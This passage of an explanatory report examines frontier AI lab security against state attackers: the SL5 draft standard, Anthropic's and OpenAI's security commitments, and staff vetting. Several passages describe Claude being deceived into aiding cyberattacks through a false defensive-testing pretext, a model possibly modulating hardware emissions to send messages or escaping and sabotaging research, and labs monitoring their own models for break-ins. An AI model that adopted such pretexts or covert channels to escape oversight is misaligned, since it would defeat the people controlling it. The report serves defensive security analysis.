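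States have the same tools. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group probably sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude did most of the work, but only a "small number" of the attacks succeeded, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks*. The hackers got Claude to help by falsely telling it that it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Tom's Hardware describes an August 2026 attack on Taiwan's government as the first that China-linked hackers had run with AI from start to finish.

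These state campaigns are evidence that AI doesn't simply erase the tiers. AI may strengthen weak and strong attackers alike and leave the gap between them about the same. A state can pay for more copies of a model and can train its own without refusals. It can also tap communications, threaten an employee's relatives or tamper with hardware before delivery. A chatbot subscription doesn't give a small group any of those powers. The tiers are blurring mainly in finding and exploiting software flaws.

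### Why both sides claim the argument

In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman uses the argument in favor of basic security. He writes that AI makes old weaknesses such as buried bugs and forgotten permissions easier to find and exploit, so companies must improve their fundamentals now. A forgotten permission that perhaps ten people in the world would have noticed can become visible to anyone with a capable model. OpenAI acted on this after the July incidents by moving a quarter of its production engineers to defense. Brockman said they found and fixed "a number of serious issues", which is good evidence that quick improvements were available and that OpenAI had not made them.

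Advocates of state-level defenses argue that if a startup can do what once took a state's hackers, a lab will face such attacks every month and can no longer treat them as remote. They can add that states will have still better tools by the time a lab finishes its basic repairs. The argument is persuasive for isolated networks and for hardware limits on the data leaving a server, because these protect the weights even when an attacker finds a new flaw in the surrounding software. It does little to support shielded rooms or government-style vetting, since easier hacking doesn't help an attacker bribe an employee or pick up a computer's emissions.

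AI also helps defenders. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and patch more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Tom's Hardware. A lab can do the same with its own code, but it usually can't inspect or repair a vendor's program. When Cathedral reported the vendor flaws in October, Anthropic had to switch the services off and wait for fixes. As labs improve their own software, attackers have more reason to target vendors instead.

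A lab may reduce its risk more by using fewer vendors than by vetting each one more strictly. Suppose, hypothetically, that a lab connects 100 outside applications to its systems, and that each has a 2% chance per year of letting an intruder in. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year is about 87%. Stricter reviews that halved each application's risk would lower that chance to 63%, while cutting the number of applications to 20 would lower it to 33%. The same effect occurs whenever a single failure is enough to let an intruder in.

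RAND puts this kind of reduction at ISL4, where a lab must have few enough exposed systems that its staff can examine each one thoroughly, often by hand. A lab could begin much earlier, since disconnecting an unused sales tool takes an afternoon. But most of the tools are in use, and the people who would lose them work in sales, recruiting and finance, far from the research that the lab wants to protect.

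## The SL5 standard and the case for starting now

A lab that connects fewer outside applications gives intruders fewer ways in. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* extends this idea to a research network with no connection to the outside world. Thiergart and colleagues released version 0.1 as a preliminary draft in March 2026. They focused on measures that a lab must plan years ahead, so the draft is useful for testing the claim that work on defenses against state attackers must start early.

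### The attacker and the assets

Six people wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025 and aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. They want labs to be able to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. They call this ability "optionality" and don't ask labs to adopt SL5 immediately.

About 100 people from labs, government and data center companies took part in the technical work. The authors thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others. These names suggest the labs took the project seriously, though the authors note that being listed does not imply endorsement. They also thank two people from Irregular, the company whose supposedly isolated test environments had an open internet connection.

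The standard is meant to defend against OC5, RAND's top tier of attacker, with about 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. Its main intended user is a lab that has almost automated its own research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor. They argue that such a lab would increasingly earn its money from research its models do internally, and less from selling access to them, which is why the standard's design would make little sense for a company that mainly runs a chatbot.

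The SL5 standard applies to "covered models", and each lab decides which of its models are capable enough to qualify. Besides the weights of these models, it covers research and software that would help an adversary build something comparable, the data going into the models, and the answers coming out. An attacker could use poisoned data to plant a hidden flaw in a model, or collect its answers to train another model (distillation). The standard is also meant to prevent sabotage, which RAND's 2024 report on weight theft did not focus on. It mentions the danger that a model itself might try to escape or sabotage research, but leaves specific measures against that to later versions.

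### What the standard inherits

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many entries contain blanks for each organization to fill in. An overlay fills in some of them for a particular purpose and adds guidance. For example, the catalog's entry on unescorted access to a building leaves the required authorization blank. The SL5 overlay fills in the highest of five staff sensitivity levels and adds that two authorized people must be present at all times.

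This format shows security engineers only what SL5 changes. The authors say a lab would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The complete overlay will build on Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle information classified as secret. IL6 incorporates FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for ordinary federal cloud services, and CNSSI 1253, which sets rules for national security systems. The online *SL5 Control Catalog* also starts from IL6, but changes some of its control selections and adds new controls.

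The March draft therefore leaves out a great deal of ordinary security. It has entries from ten of the NIST catalog's 20 families of controls, and none from the families on audit logging, incident response or staff training. Coverage within the ten is also sparse. The access control section deals with two-person approval and the screening of incoming data, but not with closing old accounts or limiting each employee's permissions. The configuration section has one entry, a requirement that only approved software can run. The draft also omits patching. A lab would get all of these missing controls from IL6, so one that built only what the March draft describes would have expensive outer defenses around a poorly run network.

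### What lies outside the boundary

The standard's protected network, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can join several sites, including offices in places such as San Francisco, through encrypted links. Smaller areas within it, called Weight Enclaves, hold the covered models and the machines that need direct access to them for training or for studying a model's internal workings.

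Nothing on the SL5 Network is open to the public, so a lab's website, public software releases and models sold over the internet would stay outside it, as would the third-party programs the lab uses for sales, recruiting and payroll. The lab couldn't sell ordinary online access to a covered model. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart listed as an open research question whether a lab at SL5 could keep running models for users at all.

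Research discussions are harder to place. The SL5 standard counts research secrets among the critical assets, so the most sensitive conversations should move inside. But it lets a lab choose its building requirements according to the threat the lab considers most important, which may be only the theft of weights and encryption keys. A lab that chose this way could comply with the building rules and still leave conversations like those on OpenAI's 2023 forum less well protected.

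### Rooms without windows

All equipment on the SL5 Network, and every place where staff use it, must be inside a "Red Zone". The rules come from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on rooms for classified work. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that also muffles sound, with no windows unless safety codes require them. The rules forbid wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Staff enter through a mantrap, a small space between two locked doors that prevents anyone from following a colleague in. If the room stores sensitive material in the open, guards must be able to respond to an alarm within five minutes.

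Shielding stops spies from picking up the faint signals that computers emit, which can reveal what a machine is processing. The racks that hold covered models need a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The SL5 standard suggests that an advanced model might vary its machine's emissions to send out messages.

Under SL5, researchers would leave their phones at the door, give up video calls, and go to another room to look something up online. Reaching SL5 takes years because shielding, clean power supplies, and sealed openings for pipes and cables should be part of the original construction. The lab also needs a site with enough space for the outer layers of security.

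### A slow exit for data

The Weight Enclaves use the bandwidth limit RAND proposed for SL4. This hardware cap on outgoing data should hold even if every other control fails. Thiergart and colleagues have not chosen a number for the cap, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the lab wants to keep an attacker from copying out the weights.

If a model takes up five terabytes and the lab wants a full copy to take at least two years, the enclave can send out at most about 80 kilobytes per second. At four characters per token, that is enough for roughly 20,000 tokens of text per second, or 400 AI researchers each writing 50 tokens per second. A lab with thousands of AI researchers would soon reach the limit. To send less text, it could remove the models' private reasoning before the text leaves the enclave, as the authors suggest. A thief might also compress the weights to a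 quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, and finish in six months, so the lab would need to account for compression when setting the limit.

Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and staff would have to carry weights between sites on encrypted drives. Labs that train one model across several data centers might have to stop or drastically change how they do it, perhaps by sending the day's updates by courier, an idea the authors call speculative. The restriction makes the decision urgent because a lab has to plan one building, with one power supply, for work it might otherwise spread over several.

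Inside an enclave, machines run only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. This prevents an intruder or a dishonest employee from running a program that searches for the weights and packages them for removal. It also rules out interactive coding, in which a researcher changes a line, runs the program and sees the result at once. This would hinder researchers who study how models work internally the most, because they need the weights and often don't know what they will try next. Other researchers could still run unreviewed experiments in confined areas of the wider SL5 Network.

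### Chips that distrust their hosts

An AI chip normally sits in a server, called the host, whose main processor sends it data and instructions. An intruder who controls the host may be able to read the model weights in the chip's memory. SL5 requires the chip to keep the host from accessing unencrypted data. Data would arrive encrypted, only the chip could decrypt it, and the chip would encrypt the results before the host could access them. Each chip would also resist physical tampering, and would prove its identity and show what software it is running before exchanging data with other chips.

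Existing chips don't provide enough protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for some of this protection, and the makers of commercial chips don't claim to stop physical attacks. Another unsolved problem is that a hostile host could combine approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. The chip could block any sequence the lab hasn't approved, or the lab could merge many small operations into a few larger ones that it has checked thoroughly. The second method needs no help from the chipmaker but makes the software harder to write.

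The chips take the longest because the lab doesn't design most of them. A manufacturer must include these features before tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the factory. A lab that asks afterwards has to wait for another generation of chips, however much it is willing to pay.

### Who may enter

Private companies can't issue government security clearances, so the standard has five "sensitivity levels" for staff. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the form that applicants for US clearances use to disclose their histories. At the two highest levels, the lab also interviews the employee and people who know them. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts, and those at the top accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The lab repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

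These measures should make it harder for a state to plant an agent or pressure an employee unnoticed, but they also slow hiring and reduce privacy. Thiergart said in her talk that US clearance procedures were too slow for the AI industry, and that splitting information into strict compartments, as government programs do, would have "prohibitive productivity costs". The standard allows provisional access during vetting if the lab adds other safeguards. A lab would still need a long time to build its vetting staff, work through state privacy laws and complete hundreds of investigations.

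Under the access rules, only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort. The standard describes that level as a specialized role for guardians of the weights, but every terminal on the SL5 Network is inside a Red Zone. In practice, a lab would have to put much of its research staff through the strictest vetting or assign escorts to those who haven't passed it.

The disclosure forms also create a new target. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) recalled that Chinese state hackers had stolen 22 million records of this kind from the US government. The forms list debts and past relationships, which a blackmailer could use. If a lab kept them on an ordinary human resources system, like the ones Cathedral entered at Anthropic, its preparations for SL5 could help a foreign intelligence service recruit its staff.

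Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting alone is enough against a state. The government may offer some help. Just Security reports that in a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting as one option. The same article says officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from working with frontier models, so labs have reason to be wary of what might come with government help.

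### How far labs have to go

Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart gave a similar estimate, slightly higher for the best labs, and said some remained far behind. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier labs at roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. For example, Anthropic let only approved programs run. It also limited the data leaving its network, but enforced the limit in the network, while SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware.

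If these estimates are right, labs gained about half a level in two years and have two more to gain, each harder than the last. But all three estimates are informed guesses, and the incidents of 2026 are a reason to doubt the latest one. A lab at SL3 should withstand a criminal syndicate, yet a startup reached Anthropic's staff messages in under 12 hours. However, RAND's levels apply to model weights, which the startup did not reach.

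### The argument for an early start

The argument for beginning work on SL5 now has four premises:

1. Some of the necessary measures take years, and extra money at the end can't speed them up much.
2. Labs can't easily add these measures to chips and buildings that already exist.
3. Models that automate AI research may arrive before a lab that waits could finish the work.
4. The theft or sabotage of such a model would do far more damage than an early start would cost.

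If all four are true, a lab should start the slow measures before it knows whether it will need them. Aschenbrenner made much the same argument in 2024, and the standard gives the argument more technical support.

The evidence for long lead times is strongest for chips, because manufacturers fix a design years before delivery. Other estimates vary widely. Ladish took from RAND's work that some of the research might need five years, and said he would love someone to prove this wrong. Thiergart said the whole effort had to happen in one or two years and was probably already three years late. The draft standard says its measures take years but doesn't estimate how long each one takes, so a lab can't yet use it to decide which contract to sign first.

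It is also unclear how hard it would be to refit existing data centers. Thiergart and colleagues write that labs can't add these capabilities at short notice, but Nevo wants the government to study whether existing data centers could be converted. If many could, a lab might safely wait longer to start construction, though it would still need early agreements with chipmakers.

The least certain premise is when models will automate research. If that happens in 2028, the task force's target of 2028 or 2029 may be too late. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosted the task force, wrote in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that SL5 would probably not arrive in time if current trends continued. In that case, starting early would at least shorten the dangerous period. If automation is 15 years away, a lab that builds now will by then have an aging facility and obsolete chips.

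Thiergart defended the fourth premise by arguing that a rival could still gain from sabotage, even if it gains less from stealing a model now that Chinese models are close behind American ones. When two countries are nearly level and AI is speeding up AI research, a few weeks' delay might decide which of them leads. A spy could corrupt a training run so subtly that the lab wasted months before noticing. She conceded that nobody knows how quickly a sabotaged lab could recover.

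"Optionality" makes an early start easier to accept, because a lab could prepare without yet imposing the restrictions on its researchers. But some measures cost much more to prepare than others. Designing a secure network or negotiating with a chipmaker costs little compared with running at SL5. Nobody can build a shielded data center in six months, however, so a lab that wants to be ready that quickly must already have the building, and will have spent nearly as much on facilities as if it had adopted SL5 outright.

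### Nevo's sprint and the wider agenda

Nevo wants the US government to bear much of this cost. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he proposes a two-to-three-year national program led by the National Security Council and the White House science office. He argues that companies will spend too little if the government leaves security to them, because they suffer only part of the harm. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, it would not affect the company's peacetime profits. A company that spent heavily on its own would also fall behind competitors that didn't.

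Nevo proposes specific jobs for agencies in software, hardware, personnel and facilities. The NSA would help labs audit their code, which can run to billions of lines, and the military research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software automatically. Other agencies would share technology that protects hardware from tampering, trace the origin of each component, and write screening rules for staff. Nevo cites the rules for workers at nuclear plants as a legal precedent.

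Nevo's plan for facilities starts with a feasibility study, followed by small pilot data centers that could run models but not train them from scratch, and then full-scale sites. The government would own these and run them with private partners, as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo estimates that the final stage would cost tens of billions of dollars. He writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and protect it from a state's highest-priority operations. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also suggests that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

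The pilots are the most persuasive part of the case for starting now. A small secure site would cost far less than a full one and would expose design mistakes before anyone repeated them on a large scale. If a lab discovered only after training that a model was dangerous, it could also move the model to the pilot site in an emergency.

Gekker and colleagues describe a broader set of projects that governments, companies and donors could fund. Besides a deterrence strategy, their experts gave high marks for importance to confidential computing (ranked fourth), joint investment partnerships between government and labs (sixth) and a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights (eighth). None of these three was among the six most cost-effective. Only the sharing of threat information and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents made both the top ten for importance and the top six for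 cost-effectiveness.

The rankings suggest that experts can think hardware defenses against states are important and still not spend their next million dollars on them. The rankings also come from a small, connected group. Nevo is a senior author of the agenda, and its first author, Gil Gekker, is one of the two Irregular employees thanked in the SL5 standard. Agreement between the agenda, the sprint and the standard is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three unconnected groups would be.

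### Can anyone afford it?

Ladish guessed that SL5 might cost an AI company about a third of its total budget, though he stressed that this estimate was rough. A lab that spent that much would have a third less for research than a rival with the same income. Ladish expected commercial incentives to lead companies to reach SL3 and perhaps SL4, but not SL5.

Leading labs could probably raise the money. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. Persuading a lab to spend the money on security while its competitors spend theirs on chips is much harder. A subsidy or a rule that applies to every lab would address this, and Thiergart suggested rewards such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations for labs that reach a high security level.

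A lab acting alone could also protect only some of its models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies begin with their most dangerous internal models, including versions without safeguards, and defend them against at least RAND's OC4 attackers. That level of defense wouldn't stop a state's best operation, but starting with a few models would let a lab learn from a small installation before paying for a large one.

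### Can anything stop a determined state?

States have stolen secrets that the US government badly wanted to keep. Ladish's example is the F-35 fighter, whose designs cost more than $50 billion to develop. He says Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies working on the aircraft and used them to reach others. Frontier AI also depends on many suppliers, and few have as much experience with spies as defense contractors do.

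Informed people can disagree widely about SL5, as an exchange on an internet forum showed. One participant argued that labs would strongly want SL5 once AI had made AI research ten times faster. The participant took SL5 to mean that one of China's highest-priority hacking operations would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. A critic who had worked in formal security replied that no one could protect a file in daily use that well for two years. The critic had assumed a somewhat larger threat than the one in RAND's definition of OC5, but learning this didn't change the critic's mind.

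The critic also thought RAND had overlooked standard spying techniques, and that no lab would accept SL5's isolation or its restrictions on suppliers. In the critic's experience, organizations that heard what real security required usually refused, then adopted something much weaker and called it equivalent. The critic leaned toward preparing for the consequences of a theft, but doubted labs would do this either, because they would first have to admit that their defenses might fail.

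The warning about weaker substitutes applies to the draft standard, which replaces government clearances with private vetting and lets a company's own security chief certify the building. To their credit, Thiergart and colleagues list both as open questions, but a lab could easily adopt the substitutes and claim full SL5.

Even the optimistic figure leaves a large risk. If two states each ran such an operation independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is between 19 and 36%. The forum's advocate of SL5 also expected labs to need even stronger protection soon afterwards.

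But a defense that eventually fails can still be worth having. Weights lose value as newer models appear, so delaying a theft by two years may be almost as good as preventing it. Ladish pointed out that a state risks exposing its most valuable hacking tools each time it uses them, so it must choose its targets. Every measure that forces it to use more of these tools makes an attack less attractive. These measures don't make a lab safe from a state that has made the lab its top target, and the critic is right that labs also need a plan for after a theft.

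### Would research slow too much?

Thiergart observed that few AI engineers would agree to live in the desert beside a data center. Labs also rely on many foreign researchers who could not get US clearances. The standard tries to accommodate both groups with secure offices in cities and private vetting that is open to noncitizens, though it is not yet settled how to check the background of someone who has lived abroad. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff what restrictions they could work under before the architects finish their plans. Asking them would also improve security, because engineers who find a rule unbearable tend to look for a way around it.

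Automation might reduce the burden on researchers. If models do most of the research inside the SL5 Network, fewer people would need to enter the Red Zones. But human researchers would still need to check what the models were doing, and the enclave rules would slow that work. A lab could end up with fast automated research and slow human supervision, which would be dangerous.

### An untested design

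The standard has no record of success because nobody has built what it describes. Many details are missing, including the bandwidth limits and how far the enclaves must be from other equipment. It also requires labs to screen all incoming data for content that could corrupt a model, although by its own account no existing method works against a sophisticated attacker.

Defenders of an early start can reply that defenses must be built before they can be tested. According to MATS, a research training program where Thiergart is a mentor, her team is building mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs. These could show fairly soon whether researchers can work under the rules and whether the bandwidth limit is practical. They would reveal less about the chips, which manufacturers have not yet made, or about whether the defenses would stop a state, since states are unlikely to disclose their attempts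 to break in.

The closest substitute for a real state attack is a test attack by the lab's own government. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. These would be a far better check than a certificate from the company's own security chief.

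## What the labs have promised and paid for

A lab that intended to build the kind of network the SL5 standard describes would have to start years ahead, so evidence of that intention should already appear in its plans and spending. Anthropic is the easiest lab to check because it has published a safety policy since 2023 and logs changes to it. It has promised strong protection against criminals. It recommends that the whole industry protect its most capable models against states, but it has not promised to do so alone.

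### The attackers Anthropic left out

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy matched dangerous abilities in a model to sets of protections called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 security was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 applied to models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic reserved ASL-4, which would protect against theft by states, for later models, such as ones that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

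Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, ASL-3 security should stop activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic put "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" out of scope, giving "novel attack chains or insider compromise" as examples of their methods. It also excluded "a small number (~10) of non-state actors with state-level resourcing or backing", reasoning that tests should confirm that an ASL-3 model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm.

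In a footnote, Anthropic narrowed its promise about employees, saying it considered "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders to be out of scope for ASL-3". It defined sophisticated insiders as anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore covered only employees who could not reach the weights. RAND's SL3 has no such exception, so Anthropic's standard was weaker on insiders than the RAND level it otherwise resembles.

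Before May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It explained the change in a log at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic associated ASL-3 with the danger that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so it thought they added little to the risk.

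That argument leaves out what a thief might do next. A single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded copy, and no one could recall it. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect the same month. It may have adjusted the standard to fit the protections it had, or been candid about what they could do.

### A recommendation instead of a promise

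Anthropic never published a list of what ASL-4 security would contain. In 2025 it promised details in a later update, but the next version of its policy, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite that no longer defined future levels by lists of controls. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical and biological weapons. For models that can automate research, it commits to pursuing the goals in a separate roadmap. Its much stronger recommendation to the industry is that models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research would probably need "security roughly in line with RAND SL4", but Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following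 these recommendations.

The recommendations also restore coverage of the insiders whom Anthropic excluded in 2025. Once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic thus accepts that someone must eventually solve this problem, but it has set no date for doing so itself.

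Anthropic's main reason is that if a careful lab stopped alone, the least careful labs would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial copy of its announcement, also cites RAND's judgment that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" without help from the national security community. But RAND made that judgment about SL5, and Anthropic recommends only SL4, so it doesn't explain why a company of Anthropic's size can't promise SL4.

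Some of Anthropic's promises to slow down remain. If it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it will match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which some labs have poor security, which is roughly the situation today. A footnote in the 2025 policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival pushed ahead without equivalent ones. But in that policy Anthropic also pledged to pause training, or even delete weights, if it could not meet ASL-3 security or find an adequate substitute.

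The policy also sets no threshold for hacking ability, though that ability is why Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. Its thresholds cover only weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), hacking ability still drove more of the changes in Anthropic's report than anything else, including changes to the appendix on protecting the weights. Anthropic publishes such a report every three to six months. This latest one covers events only up to July 15, eight days before Anthropic began searching for break-ins by its own models (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

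### The moonshots and the small repairs

Anthropic's roadmap shows that basic security work and state-level defenses needed the same people. In February 2026 the company set a goal of starting "moonshot" projects because it might one day face "the world's best-resourced attackers", according to its archive page *Previous goals* (2026). By April it had chosen two projects.

One was a small imitation of a highly secure research environment, with isolated networks and physical protection, to measure how much it would slow researchers down. The other was a way to verify that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, which would expose an attacker who had secretly altered the model. Anthropic planned to finish an inventory of the components for the secure environment, with rough costs and timelines, by May 15.

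On May 5 Anthropic postponed that deadline to September 30. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) explains that the company had moved the resources to "Leveling up across the board", a long list of security improvements due by July 1, 2027. The list is based on the idea that security depends on the weakest link and requires getting "a large number of small things right". Anthropic judged that faster progress on these improvements would do more for safety. It was also "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one or two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

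This is the clearest public example of a lab choosing between basic security and preparation for a state attacker. Anthropic chose the basics and delayed the slow work by four and a half months. The episode also supports the worry of those who want an early start. The exploratory study was small enough to survive the delay, but Anthropic postponed its deadline as soon as it needed the staff for more immediate work.

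By October, Anthropic had built the prototype, studied which systems would take longest to change for air-gapped operation, and started using some of the controls. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", which sounds more hopeful than its view in May. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic to detect tampering, and had caught one harmless glitch. It declared the moonshot goals broadly achieved and removed them from the roadmap. The list of improvements is now the only goal listed under security.

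The prototype mostly left out physical security "in favor of other work". This is unfortunate for a company building its own data centers, because the SL5 standard warns that shielding should be part of the original construction. Anthropic added data center security to its list in October, but that could mean anything from better fences to shielded rooms.

Even the ordinary work may finish too late, since Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, some months before the July deadline. The deadline is also not binding, as Anthropic calls such targets "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi sees nothing wrong in principle with having such goals alongside firm commitments, but objects that the policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about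 releasing models. The public grading has some value, since without it no outsider would know about the choice Anthropic made in May.

### Approved programs and a slow exit

Anthropic reports two controls that go some way toward SL4. One is allowlisting, which lets a computer run only programs the company has approved. Before a program starts, the operating system checks its signature or digital fingerprint against a list and blocks the program if there is no match. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the program hidden inside won't run. The update page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists allowlisting among 17 groups of controls planned in October 2024. The plans also included decoy model weights to trap intruders and regular sweeps for listening devices.

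Allowlisting doesn't stop people from misusing an approved program. Ding, for example, copied Google's designs with the Notes application on his company laptop. Researchers also write new code all day, and a lab that approves a general tool for running code in effect approves whatever the tool runs, unless it also checks the code. Allowlisting on staff laptops doesn't protect data that a vendor holds on its own servers.

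The other control is a limit on how fast data can leave the network. For example, if the weights took up 2 terabytes and the lab capped outgoing data at 10 megabytes per second, a full copy would take about 56 hours. Over an uncapped one-gigabit-per-second connection, it would take less than four and a half hours.

A theft that began at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish at about 2 a.m. on Monday, so the cap gives the lab a weekend to notice, which helps only if someone is on duty. The cap also has to apply to the network as a whole, because if each of ten machines had its own 10-megabyte allowance, a thief who controlled all ten could finish in under six hours. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the original 56 hours to 14.

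The cap on outbound data is a strong defense against a criminal gang, because the gang has to stay undetected for days while sending data at a conspicuous rate. It is less reliable against an insider. An engineer with access to the weights might copy them to a drive and carry it out, or give a colleague a plausible reason to raise the cap. Anthropic's rule that two people must authorize sensitive access helps more against insiders.

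A state could make the same copy at a hundredth of the cap, which would take about 231 days but make the traffic much easier to hide. It might also take over the network equipment that enforces Anthropic's limit, whereas the hardware limit in SL4 would be harder to defeat. No practical cap protects research secrets from any of these attackers, because a one-megabyte design document could be copied out in a tenth of a second at 10 megabytes per second.

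### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, does have a threshold for hacking ability. Models that reach the "Critical" level, or that OpenAI expects to reach it, need additional safeguards during development, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises the principle but finds the details vague or missing, including which measures OpenAI would add and when.

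OpenAI had to supply some of those details in August 2026, when internal tests suggested that its Astra model might be Critical. OpenAI required stricter isolation for training and testing and widened its monitoring. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* attributes the new rules to those test results and to the Hugging Face attack.

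Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and their reinforcement learning, and had missed some other work in which models used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The new system examines a model's internal activity at every token the model produces and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power.

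These rules mainly defend against OpenAI's own models. OpenAI describes security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect". Isolation and monitoring also hinder a human intruder, but do little against a bribed employee with legitimate access or a chip tampered with before delivery.

OpenAI wrote that the higher standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI might have lost less time if it had strengthened the isolation before an incident forced it to. The work continued into October, when thezvi discussed OpenAI's attempt to secure its training environment. The same newsletter used the phrase "More work left to do" to sum up the result of a test in which METR attacked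 OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

Google and Meta also have safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at only 34%, and the median was 18%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Three other companies mentioned a similar role, but Google and Meta did not.

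The scores cover risk management in general and predate Anthropic's rewrite, so they are weak evidence of which lab is hardest to steal from. They do show how much discretion companies keep by using phrases such as "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues also note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it still gives the company's lawyers a reason to favor goals over commitments in the framework.

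### Engineers, former spies and office walls

Anthropic's stock-market filing is the natural place to look for its security budget, but it is unconfirmed whether the filing includes one. Many of the numbers were still blank when the company filed in October, according to thezvi. Companies also tend to count security under broader categories such as research or administration, so for now staffing is a better guide to security spending.

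In 2025 Anthropic expected roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work on ASL-3 security or in related areas. After the 2026 incidents, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In a company of 3,000 people that would be 5%, although some of those engineers have jobs that do little to prevent theft. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes some of the hardening from this period, including wider monitoring of the AI agents its staff use and controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. OpenAI similarly moved a quarter of its production engineers to defense.

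Labs are also spending on staff and advisers who understand espionage. Constantin, summarizing a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

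Labs are also restricting access within their offices. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its buildings, and it has different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures would have made it harder to plant a recorder in a conference room, but they still provide far less protection than rooms built for classified work.

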